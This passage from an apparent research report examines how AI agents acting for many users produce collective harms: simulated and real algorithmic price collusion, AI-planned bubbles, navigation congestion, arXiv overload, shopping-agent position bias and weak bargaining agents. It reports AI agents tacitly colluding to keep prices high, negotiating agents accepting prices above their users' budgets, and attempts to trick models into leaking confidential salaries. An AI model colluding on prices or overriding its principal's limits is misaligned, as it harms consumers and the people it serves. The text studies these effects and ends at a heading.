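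They did so in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the programs could detect aggressive trading from a large price move, and they responded by trading aggressively themselves. The researchers call this mechanism "artificial intelligence", and it works like the shops' threat. When there was a lot, prices revealed too little for that, but the programs learned to be cautious by mistake, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". If a large order lost money through bad luck, a program lowered its estimate for large orders and stopped placing them, so the estimate stayed too low. If a large order did well through good luck, the program kept placing large orders, and the later results corrected the estimate.

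In either case, prices reflect less of the traders' information, and other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, considers such results a credible guide to real markets because an AI agent, unlike a human volunteer, has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. But the simulated market is much simpler than a real one, and nobody has data on which traders use which algorithms.

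The same three economists later gave the programs the ability to plan ahead, in work that Goldstein dates to 2025 and that Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented to a wider audience that October. The simulated market also contained investors who buy because prices are rising. The programs learned to buy together, push the price above the share's true value and then sell to these investors. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains that this is harder than keeping prices high in a shop, because every trader is tempted to sell before the others once the price is far too high, and because traders have little means of punishing anyone if no bubble forms. The programs overcame both obstacles in simulation. If real agents did the same, they would profit from the feedback that deepens market crashes.

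### Petrol stations and rented flats

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, and the best of it predates language models. German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Stephanie Assad and colleagues, 2024) used these data and found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. An early version from 2020 put the increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had adopted.

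One would expect this if the programs needed time to learn that price cuts are unprofitable. A tool that simply recommended high prices would probably have raised margins sooner, and also at stations whose competitor did not use it. The data do not show which stations bought the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behavior, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. Stations that expected to gain may also have been more likely to adopt the software, so the study relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which a single station's prospects should hardly affect. Nobody outside the companies has seen the programs at work, so the threat is still only inferred from prices.

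Rental software in the United States may keep prices high in a different way, because one company advises many competing landlords. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that rents rose more in good times and fell more in bad times in buildings with pricing software than in other buildings, as they would with a better forecasting tool. But where more landlords used such software, rents were also higher overall, and the pattern fitted coordination better than independent pricing. They estimated the effect at about $25 per flat per month, while the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated it at about $70 in December 2024. Both figures depend on models of what rents would have been without the software, and the gap between them suggests they are imprecise.

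Language models have not set real prices for long enough to allow a similar study. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese platform for second-hand goods, already use generative AI pricing tools.

### What competition law counts as an agreement

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". If the owners of the two fan shops agreed on $50 over the phone, they would be committing a crime. If each charges $50 only because it expects the other to respond to a cut, they are probably acting lawfully, even though customers pay the same price. Courts have long allowed competitors to watch and match each other's prices, partly because it would be hard to order a shop to ignore prices it can see across the street.

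A court can infer an agreement from circumstances, including a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a company that deals with each of them. A shared pricing tool may therefore create a legal risk. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, which it used to advise all of them.

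Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage can keep recommending rents but may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate them. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It also has to accept a monitor and change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing or pay a fine. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent could not see the other's past prices, and they see this as support for the government's case. The support is indirect because their agents had separate tools and saw prices that would normally be public.

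In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same company's pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each buying a licence for the same software. The guests did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another. The software did not share one hotel's confidential information with the others, and the hotels were free to reject its recommendations. By this reasoning, two fan shops do nothing wrong by independently subscribing to the same assistant.

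Two states have since gone further than federal law. A New York law that took effect on 15 December 2025 applies only to rental housing. It covers software that recommends rents using data from several landlords, even if the data are public. The law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on these recommendations as having agreed not to compete. RealPage has challenged the law in court as a restriction on free speech.

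California's law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It is illegal to use one as part of a conspiracy or to pressure somebody to adopt its recommended price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But the law would still not cover tacit collusion between two shops with separate tools, or most of what happened in the experiments.

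Dou and colleagues argue that this leaves AI collusion largely beyond the reach of competition law, which depends on evidence of communication or shared intent. Enforcers still may not excuse companies that do not know how their tools work. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### A cartel without members

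Both fan sellers authorized an agent to set prices and told it to earn as much as possible in the long run. Neither authorized a cartel, but unlike the savers whose assistant emptied their bank, they would have little reason to withdraw their permission if they learned that their agents were holding the price at $50. The agents also did what their owners wanted. Two of the four tests for an unplanned outcome therefore raise no concern, and asking users whether they are satisfied would not reveal the problem.

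Customers object because the high prices harm them in a way that competition law exists to prevent, even if the law as written may not apply. The owners' permission does not excuse this harm, because a shop owner has no right to approve price fixing at other people's expense. If both owners had read their agents' plans and explicitly agreed to them, they would have made a lawful outcome illegal.

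It is also hard to say which owner's agent is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini usually did most to keep the price high, but the DeepSeek and Claude sellers that priced just below it earned more. A regulator looking for the shop that gained most would therefore find one that had only followed another shop's high price.

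## Congestion and redistribution: one user's gain at others' expense

When two shops' agents hold the price of fans at $50, the shops gain at their customers' expense. An assistant working for a driver, a job applicant or a shopper can also benefit its user at other people's expense, even if the user has no power over prices.

Sometimes the others lose through *congestion*, in which each use of a shared resource slows it down or spoils it for everyone else. One more car on a busy road delays the cars behind it, and nobody gains the time their drivers lose. Others can also lose through a *pecuniary externality*, an effect that works only through prices, so that one side gains what the other loses. When the heatwave raised the price of fans to $50, for example, the extra money the other shoppers paid went to the sellers.

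### Why economists rarely object to price changes

Economists usually treat a pecuniary externality as harmless because the gains and losses cancel out. The higher price is also useful. At $50, a shopper who would pay at most $45 goes without a fan, which leaves one for someone in a hot attic flat who would pay $80.

The formal version of this defence is the first theorem of welfare economics. If a market exists for everything people care about, no buyer or seller can influence prices alone, and everyone is well informed, then no alternative to the market outcome could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. A rule against raising prices for other people would therefore prevent no waste, but would forbid many ordinary purchases.

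The defence is weaker when a market is missing. If the invented bank sells its loans in a hurry, the buyers gain what the bank loses. But the low price may also force other banks with similar loans to lend less, and a baker who loses a credit line as a result could not have insured against it. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that price effects generally do not cancel out when such markets are missing or when some people know more than others.

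Market power also undermines it, because customers can lose more than sellers gain, as they did when the two fan shops kept their prices high.

Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't determine who ends up with the money. It could hold even if disabled people always paid more than others. Many countries forbid businesses to treat customers or applicants worse because of disability, race or sex, even if doing so would produce more total gains than losses.

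Congestion counts as a loss without any such exceptions, because nobody gains the time that others waste. It often arises because people can use something scarce, such as road space, without paying for it.

### Two roads and 100 drivers

The British economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. In a modern version, 100 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city every morning on one of two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it.

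| Drivers on the short road | Time on the short road (minutes) | Average time for all 100 drivers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 |
| 25 | 15 | 48.75 |
| 50 | 30 | 45 |
| 75 | 45 | 48.75 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 |

If *x* is the share of drivers on the short road, the average time is

60(1 − *x*) + 60*x* × *x* = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²),

which is smallest when *x* is one half.

An even split does not last if drivers choose for themselves. A driver who switches from the long road to the short one arrives in 30.6 minutes instead of 60, saving 29.4 minutes. The switch also delays each of the 50 drivers already on the short road by 0.6 minutes, or 30 minutes in total, but none of that delay falls on the driver who switches. The short road is never slower than the long one, so drivers keep switching until all 100 are on it and everyone takes 60 minutes. With an even split, half of them would take 30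 minutes and the other half would still take 60.

The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this is the worst case when delays grow linearly with traffic. In any such network, drivers who each choose the fastest route take at most a third longer on average than they would under the best possible plan.

A navigation app can cause this loss just by informing people. Suppose that 50 of the drivers have always taken the long road out of habit, so the average journey is 45 minutes. The app correctly shows them that the short road is currently the fastest route, at 30 minutes, and they all switch. The short road soon takes 60 minutes, so they end up saving no time, and the other 50 drivers, who used to arrive in 30 minutes, lose half an hour.

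Pigou's remedy was to charge people for the harm they cause others. With drivers split evenly between the two roads, the right toll for the short one is whatever 30 minutes are worth to a driver, which makes the roads equally attractive. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to multiply the traffic that websites have to pay for. They see Pigou's principle in "pay-per-crawl", a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for their visits.

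### Navigation apps on real roads

Pigou's example shows that good advice can make traffic worse, but not how often it does. Most of the evidence on real cities comes from simulations. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) simulates traffic in Salt Lake City with data from Google and Utah's transport department. In the simulation, drivers who followed Google Maps cut their travel time by 6.5% and their emissions by 1.7%. The data come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier than usual, and the researchers expect larger savings in heavier traffic. These figures cover only the drivers who used the app, and other drivers may have gained or lost time.

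*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulates traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In every city and with every service, as more drivers followed the recommendations, drivers collectively used fewer different roads. This is another example of correlation, because similar advice sends people to the same places. In light traffic, the services still reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

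Studies of smaller networks report worse results. According to *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021), most of them model a single corridor or a few roads and find that congestion rises with the share of drivers who use an app. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) also treats longer total travel time as a well-known problem. These results may be right for the networks studied, because an app helps most when it leads drivers around a jam they didn't know about, and a model with only a few roads has few alternative routes.

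AI agents that choose routes themselves could also cause congestion by all making the same choice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents repeatedly chose between two roads. When they received only numerical reports, their average journey settled between 67 and 74 minutes. The researchers then replaced the reports with an advisory that pointed to one road and included a warning. In the next round, every agent took the other road, and the journey took 100 minutes. The average stayed between 91 and 96 minutes in later rounds.

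When the researchers switched back from the advisory to the numerical reports, between 96% and 100% of the agents moved to the road that had been almost empty, which became as crowded as the other had been. The swings faded over the following rounds. The researchers had replaced the whole message, so these runs cannot show how much of the effect came from the warning itself. Still, people who got the warning took the less crowded road, so a message that works for human drivers may fail with agents that all interpret it the same way.

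On side streets, by contrast, the people who lose aren't the app's users. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) described a narrow hillside street in Los Angeles, next to a congested freeway, where about thirty cars were queuing by 7 a.m. A resident blamed Waze, a navigation app that had about 50 million users at the time. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists the problems such traffic can cause: noise, pollution, worn-out roads, danger outside schools and queues that block the way to hospitals. It also notes that the drivers' savings are sometimes negligible.

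Neither source measures these effects, and counts of side-street traffic from before and after the apps arrived seem to be rare. Rerouting does not always harm residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic in the village of Schattdorf and estimates how much nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant in exhaust, reaches people's homes. Levels were highest without rerouting. When 5% of vehicles could change route every six minutes, a cluster of badly polluted streets largely disappeared, and raising that share made little further difference. The result comes from a single run, and Schattdorf has several parallel routes. A village with one main road would have had less to gain.

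### More papers than volunteers can check

The shared resource can also be other people's attention. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check each submission first. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the figures for arXiv:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
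| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions doubled over eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many independent papers one person could produce, so moderators only had to restrict the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have raised that limit, and nobody knows yet what it is now.

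Some of the increase is probably good research that AI has made faster. But arXiv also reports more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers dividing one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time (Gault, 2026). These authors get longer publication lists, but other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

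Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once, which it calls a stopgap. It had already stopped accepting some types of computer science papers, required newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author, and introduced one-year bans for AI "slop". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

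The record does not prove that the cap failed, because the total might have been higher without it. A limit per author also does little about growth that comes from many authors. Suppose 1,000 people submit five papers each and 35,000 submit one each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two papers per person removes 3,000 of these. If another 5,200 people then submit one paper each, the total rises to 42,200. The cap can still make the queue fairer, because it limits how much of the moderators' time any one author can take up.

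### Cover letters that no longer tell applicants apart

An employer's attention is scarce in the same way, but AI-written job applications also damage the credibility of tailored letters, which all applicants share. A carefully tailored letter used to be evidence about its writer. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that such a *signal* works only if it takes effort and the effort is more worthwhile for able people than for others. If software writes every letter, employers learn little from any of them.

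Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Applicants for coding jobs send a short proposal and name a price, usually between $30 and $250. The two economists used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job. They used click records to determine how long applicants had spent on each proposal and whether they had used the AI writing tool that the website introduced in April 2023.

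Before language models became common, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chance of getting the job as much as asking for $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because applicants who put more effort into their proposals were more likely to complete the job. Once the models were common, employers gave tailoring far less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would succeed. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from applicants who had put in less effort.

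To estimate who gained and lost, Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to model the market, then removed proposals from the model. Applicants could then compete only on price and the information in their profiles.

| Outcome | Change without proposals |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| How often employers hire the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
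| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | less than +1% |
| Total gain for both sides | −1% |

The most able workers lose for two reasons. Employers can no longer recognize them, since profiles explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. They also tend to charge more, which hurts them when employers choose on price. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, and these effects roughly cancel out. Most of the change is therefore redistribution, from able workers to less able ones and, through lower pay, from workers to employers. The 1% drop in the total is a net loss.

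The simulation is an extreme case because it makes letters completely useless. It also leaves out other effects of AI, such as making programmers more productive. Employers who interview candidates and check references would probably lose less information than those who hire a stranger for a $100 task.

No single applicant can prevent this. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that software help with writing an application significantly increases a person's chance of being hired. An applicant who refuses that help has a worse letter than the others and doesn't make their letters more informative. Refusing is like staying on the long road, except that a driver who stays there saves other drivers some time.

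### The seller in the top row

Shopping assistants redistribute money between sellers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that different models favour different products. In its experiments, each agent saw a mock web shop with eight products in two rows of four and was told to choose something good for a typical person. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines. The experiments shuffled the products' positions at random and varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure how much each affected the choice.

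Some brands of stapler got no sales. If most shoppers used these agents, a seller could lose its whole market without changing anything. Position also affected sales. Among eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. If a million shoppers used this agent, moving from the corner to the middle of the top row would bring a seller roughly 180,000 extra sales, all taken from the other seven sellers.

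Telling the models to ignore position did little to change this. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A model update can also suddenly redistribute sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version but the top row in its final version.

Sellers can take advantage of such habits. The researchers had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. The change had no clear effect in three-quarters of cases, but in one case it added almost 24 points. The experiment changed only one seller's description at a time. If all eight sellers rewrote theirs, much of the advantage might disappear.

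When a seller loses customers to a better or cheaper product, the loss is a harmless pecuniary externality. The loss is harder to defend when the other product won because of its position on the page, since the sale then rewards neither quality nor price. Shoppers can lose too. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. But the experiment did not include human shoppers, who also favour the top of a page, so it cannot show that agents concentrate demand more than people do. Users would probably also spread their purchases more widely if they told their agents what they wanted. The models tested date from 2025, so today's agents may behave differently.

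A platform and its sellers might both exploit these habits. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models this possibility. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) summarize its result as showing that platforms and sellers, without any agreement, separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the agents' biases and harm consumers. For example, a platform might choose which products appear at the top while sellers adapt their listings.

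The harm depends heavily on the model's assumption that agents give far more weight to a product's position than to its quality and price. Position can add 1.30 to a product's score, while the whole range of quality and price is worth only about 0.15. The mock shop gives weaker support for this assumption, because a rating a quarter of a star higher was enough to make up for being in the bottom row with all three agents. Exploiting shared biases is a plausible strategy, but the model probably overstates how much consumers would lose.

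### When the other side has a better agent

In a negotiation over price, one side's gain is the other's loss. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget and had to get the lowest price it could. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself.

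To measure how much weaker agents lose in negotiations, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When two strong agents bargained, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid roughly 2% more than strong buyers did. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer received 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 received 14% less.

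For a $30,000 car, 2% is $600. A lower price takes a larger share of the seller's profit than of the price, because the whole reduction comes out of profit. A dealer who paid $25,000 for the car and sells it for 9.5% less, at $27,150, makes a profit of $2,150 instead of $5,000.

Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers whose small phone-based models have to bargain with a merchant's much larger one. In their figures, however, a weak agent costs a seller far more than it costs a buyer. A household that uses a cheap assistant to sell its old car to a dealer might therefore lose more than one that uses the same assistant to buy a car. The size of either loss is uncertain, because the comparison is in dollars, which gives expensive homes much more weight than electronics, and all the models are from 2025 or earlier. But people will probably still differ in how good an assistant they can afford.

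One bad deal is an ordinary risk of bargaining, but bad deals become an aggregate outcome when millions of people rely on the same weak agents and the same group keeps losing. If that group is mostly poor, money moves from poorer users to richer ones or to companies. Buying everyone a better agent might not help much overall, because an advantage disappears once the other side has it too.

Some agents also broke their instructions. The smaller of the two weak Qwen models accepted a price above the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in about 6%. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. A firm spending limit would keep agents within budget, but it would not prevent the 2% loss, because the user's permission still covers a slightly worse price.

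### Which of these outcomes are wrong?

The four tests for an unplanned outcome give less clear answers here than for the bank run. The answers below are judgements, and most depend on which users one asks.

| Outcome | Would users withdraw permission? | Does it defeat their aims? | Does it harm outsiders in a way a rule exists to prevent? | Does it bypass a body entitled to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
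| Through traffic on side streets | Probably not | No, if they save time | Sometimes | Often |
| A flood of papers | Some would | Partly | Yes | No |
| Uninformative cover letters | Able applicants would | Yes, for able applicants | No | No |
| Sales that depend on position | Some would | Partly | Usually not | No |
| Worse deals for weak agents | Many would | Partly | No | No |

Traffic on side streets is the clearest case of harm to people who gave no permission. Drivers have a right to use public streets, but councils decide which roads should carry through traffic, and some streets have limits meant to protect residents from noise or heavy vehicles. An app that sends thousands of cars down a residential street changes the council's plan without its approval. arXiv requires papers to meet its standards, and submissions that fall short burden moderators and readers. But arXiv still controls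 its own rules and has already changed its limits several times.

No rule entitles good programmers to have employers notice their well-written letters. Able applicants object that a tool they accepted to improve their chances has lowered those chances. Less able applicants got what they wanted from the same tool, so applicants as a whole might not vote against it.

Sellers have no general right to keep their customers either. That can change if a platform uses its control over positions to favour its own products, which the European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from doing. In the negotiations, the person on the other side is a party to the deal rather than an outsider, and the law mostly lets people make poor bargains. The law is less likely to allow a company's agent to offer customers worse prices because of their race or sex, even if each customer had authorized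 an assistant to accept those prices.

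## Loyalty to one user when the same assistant serves millions

Some people who lose from an assistant's actions are customers of the same provider. In the savings case, all one million savers used the assistant, and moving 300,000 of them left the other 700,000 with a weaker bank. One view is that each copy should serve its own user and leave the combined effect to banks, regulators and the law. Another is that an assistant making the same choice in hundreds of thousands of accounts has to consider that effect itself.

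### The case for undivided loyalty

Agency law starts from loyalty to the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that a human agent has a *fiduciary duty* to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the task. The agent may not help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for somebody else. Principals need this protection because they cannot watch everything an agent does or write instructions for every situation. For example, a saver who is asleep when the rumour spreads cannot step in, and so depends on this protection completely.

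An assistant that quietly held back a saver's transfer to protect the bank would break such a duty. If the bank then failed, the saver would have lost money by trusting the assistant. Other users would hear about it, and many would switch to an assistant that moved faster.

The assistant is also badly placed to protect the bank. Each copy sees one account and the news, but not how many other savers are leaving or whether a regulator is about to step in. Deposit insurance and cash requirements exist partly so that savers do not have to protect the banking system themselves. If a provider decided which banks savers should stay with, it would have a power that nobody gave it, and one mistake could keep a million people's savings in a failing bank.

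### The case for weighing the shared choice

Kolt doubts that single-minded loyalty is the right aim for AI agents, because it leaves out everyone except the agent's user. An agent that runs an online shop might serve its owner well by charging some customers unfair prices or buying from suppliers that damage the environment. Kolt would like agents to promote a wider range of interests.

The argument is stronger in the savings case because the 700,000 savers who lose are also the assistant's users and gave it the same instruction as the others. If the assistant owes loyalty to each saver, a policy that makes most of them less safe is a poor way to provide it.

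Kolt mentions a related argument by the legal scholar Jack Balkin that a social media company with enough users may serve the public by serving all of them. Lina Khan and David Pozen, critics of his approach, reply that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". Both points apply to the assistant, because serving all the savers would protect the bank but would mean refusing some of their requests.

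Existing law offers limited help with conflicts among an agent's principals. Kolt quotes the scholar Steven Schwarcz, who finds that agency law concentrates on the agent's duty to a given principal and deals less with such conflicts. An agent can often resolve a conflict by getting everyone's informed consent, but Kolt considers this "highly impractical if not impossible" for a system with millions of users.

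A duty to weigh every effect on everybody would also make an assistant useless. It might hesitate to buy its user the last fan in the shop because someone else could need it. The duty makes more sense if it applies only when the harm comes from repeating the same action for many users.

### Choosing a policy

When all copies of a model decide alike, each decision amounts to choosing a policy, which means picking one response for all similar requests. A saver can truthfully say that a single withdrawal changes nothing, but this doesn't excuse the model's decision, because the same answer applies to every account in the same situation.

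The difference affects the savers' money. If the rumour is false, the bank's loans bring in $8.3 billion by the end of the year, as in the earlier example. Suppose that if it is true, they bring in only $4 billion, and buyers in a quick sale pay 35% of what the bank lent.

| | Rumour is false | Rumour is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves: each saver gets | $10,300 | $6,000 |
| 300,000 leave: each of them gets | $10,000 | $10,000 |
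| 300,000 leave: each saver who stays gets | about $9,740 | about $3,670 |
| 300,000 leave: average for all savers | about $9,820 | about $5,570 |

If only one saver leaves, that saver gives up $300 if the rumour is false and saves $4,000 if it is true, so leaving is worthwhile if the chance that the rumour is true is above about 7%. But across all million savers, the transfers lose money on average whether or not the rumour is true, because they force the bank to sell loans cheaply. If it is true, the 300,000 who leave gain $1.2 billion in total and the others lose about $1.6 billion.

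Savers who did not know whether they would have a second account ready would prefer an assistant that leaves their money where it is, but those who already have one might knowingly choose an assistant that moves their money first. Thinking in terms of policies therefore does not remove the conflict between the two groups.

It is also unclear whether a single copy should reason this way. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that people who know they think alike should choose as if they were choosing for everyone, an idea he called *superrationality*. The usual objection is that one copy's decision does not cause the other copies' decisions. A provider does not have to settle this dispute, because its training and instructions do cause the copies to act alike. The earlier calculation of expected harm also supported assessing the provider's choice of response rather than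 any single transfer.

How much a policy matters depends on the provider's size. A provider that served 5% of the savers would move about 15,000 accounts, too few to endanger the bank. If it held back while all the others moved, its users would end up at the back of the queue. Each small provider is in a position much like that of a single saver. Providers could jointly promise to hold back, but that could raise questions under competition law. These problems with holding back are probably the best practical argument for undivided loyalty.

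### When many principals pay one agent

Economists have studied agents with several principals for decades. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) analyses principals who separately try to influence the same agent. For example, several manufacturers may sell through one sales agent, each wanting the agent to spend more time on its own products. In the model, each principal offers a payment that depends on the result, without coordinating with the others or seeing what the agent does. The agent cares only about the total payment on offer, and the principals care only about their average profit, not risk.

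Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals together never pay more than necessary for the action the agent takes. If a cheaper set of payments would get the same action, any one principal could cancel out the others' offers with its own and put the cheaper total in their place.

But the separate offers lead the agent to the best action for the principals as a group only if the principals could have achieved the ideal result at the ideal cost by cooperating. If the agent's hidden behavior would leave them short of that ideal even when they cooperate, acting separately generally leaves them worse off still. The model also barely restricts how the gains are divided. According to Bernheim and Whinston, each principal can count only on what it would have had without the agent.

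Savers do not make such offers. They might all pay the same subscription, and none can pay the assistant extra to consider the people who stay behind. The baker who loses a credit line cannot make any offer. The model fits a shopping assistant better if sellers can pay the assistant's provider for sales. If shoppers pay the same whatever the assistant recommends, a provider that responds only to money will favour the sellers.

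An outcome that benefits the principals can also harm others. In an earlier model, *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1985) found that firms that independently hire the same marketing agent can end up charging the collusive price. Two fan shops might both end up charging $50 this way even if they never discussed prices.

### When the agent has to learn what people want

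A second group of models does not involve payments. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to satisfy a person's wishes, which it can only infer from the person's actions. They share a goal, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people. The robot tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares only about their own.

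This gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three members of a savings club each name the share of the club's money they want in stocks, and the assistant uses the average. Two members ask for 20%. The third wants 40%, but answering honestly would make the average about 27%. By asking for 80%, the third member gets 40%.

Fickinger and colleagues built a program that finds such exaggerations for a common method of learning from demonstrations. They also used a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1973 to prove that the problem extends beyond this method. When people's demonstrations have little direct effect on their own payoffs, any fixed rule that can lead to more than two outcomes and does not let one person decide everything will sometimes reward somebody for misleading the robot.

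A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), describes a solution in which people have less reason to mislead the robot because they lose some reward by doing so. Suppose rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*, and a person gives the direct result of their own action β times as much weight as the robot's action. A misleading action then loses the person at least β and gains them at most *M*, so honesty is always best if β is greater than *M*. A smaller β also helps. In a vote with three voters and three options, raising β from 0 to 1 reduced the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

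This matters if a provider wants to ask its users about a policy for bank runs. People face real consequences when they move their own money but not when they answer a survey, so many would have a reason to answer "very" if asked how urgently they needed to be among the first to withdraw.

When the robot serves several people, it also has to learn how strongly each of them feels about the options, whereas for one person it only needs to know the favourite. If two club members slightly prefer stocks but the third could not afford any loss, following the majority could be worse for the group as a whole.

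These models do not establish that the sum of payoffs is the right goal. Another possible goal, mentioned in the first paper, is to do as well as possible for whoever ends up worst off. In the table of savers' payoffs, leaving the money in the bank is the best choice under both goals. The goals could conflict in other cases, and which one an assistant should pursue can't be derived from the mathematics.

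### How language models handle several users

Most assistants are built for one person at a time. Their chat format usually has a single user role, and developers train them to satisfy whoever fills it. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 models handle instructions from several people in the same organization.

In one test, users with different levels of authority made requests that sometimes conflicted. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it. Each model had to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. Nearly all the models carried out instructions correctly less often when requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Accuracy fell from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 94% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

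In another test, the model had to guard confidential information, such as salaries, while some users tried to trick it into revealing it. In a third, it had to find a meeting time that suited everybody. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models.

| Model | Keeps information from unauthorized users | Helps authorized users | Finds a valid meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
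| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked private information, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. Another language model played the users in the privacy and meeting tests, and Yang and colleagues found that the meeting results changed depending on which model they used for this.

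These tests measured whether the model followed a rule that somebody else had supplied. The chief executive outranked the engineer, and a list determined who could see the salaries, but nobody has ranked the million savers. The model in the office also received all the conflicting requests together, whereas each copy of the savings assistant receives only one. A perfect score on these tests would therefore do little to prevent a bank run.

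*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but ended up affecting other people. It distinguishes additional users from non-users, who are affected by the assistant but never operate it. The baker is a non-user. The review covers shared use, tasks that one person delegates to another's assistant, and devices that pick up a bystander's speech, among other situations. These are mostly problems of information and access, and solving them would not reveal how many savers were about to leave the same bank.

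### What developers tell their models

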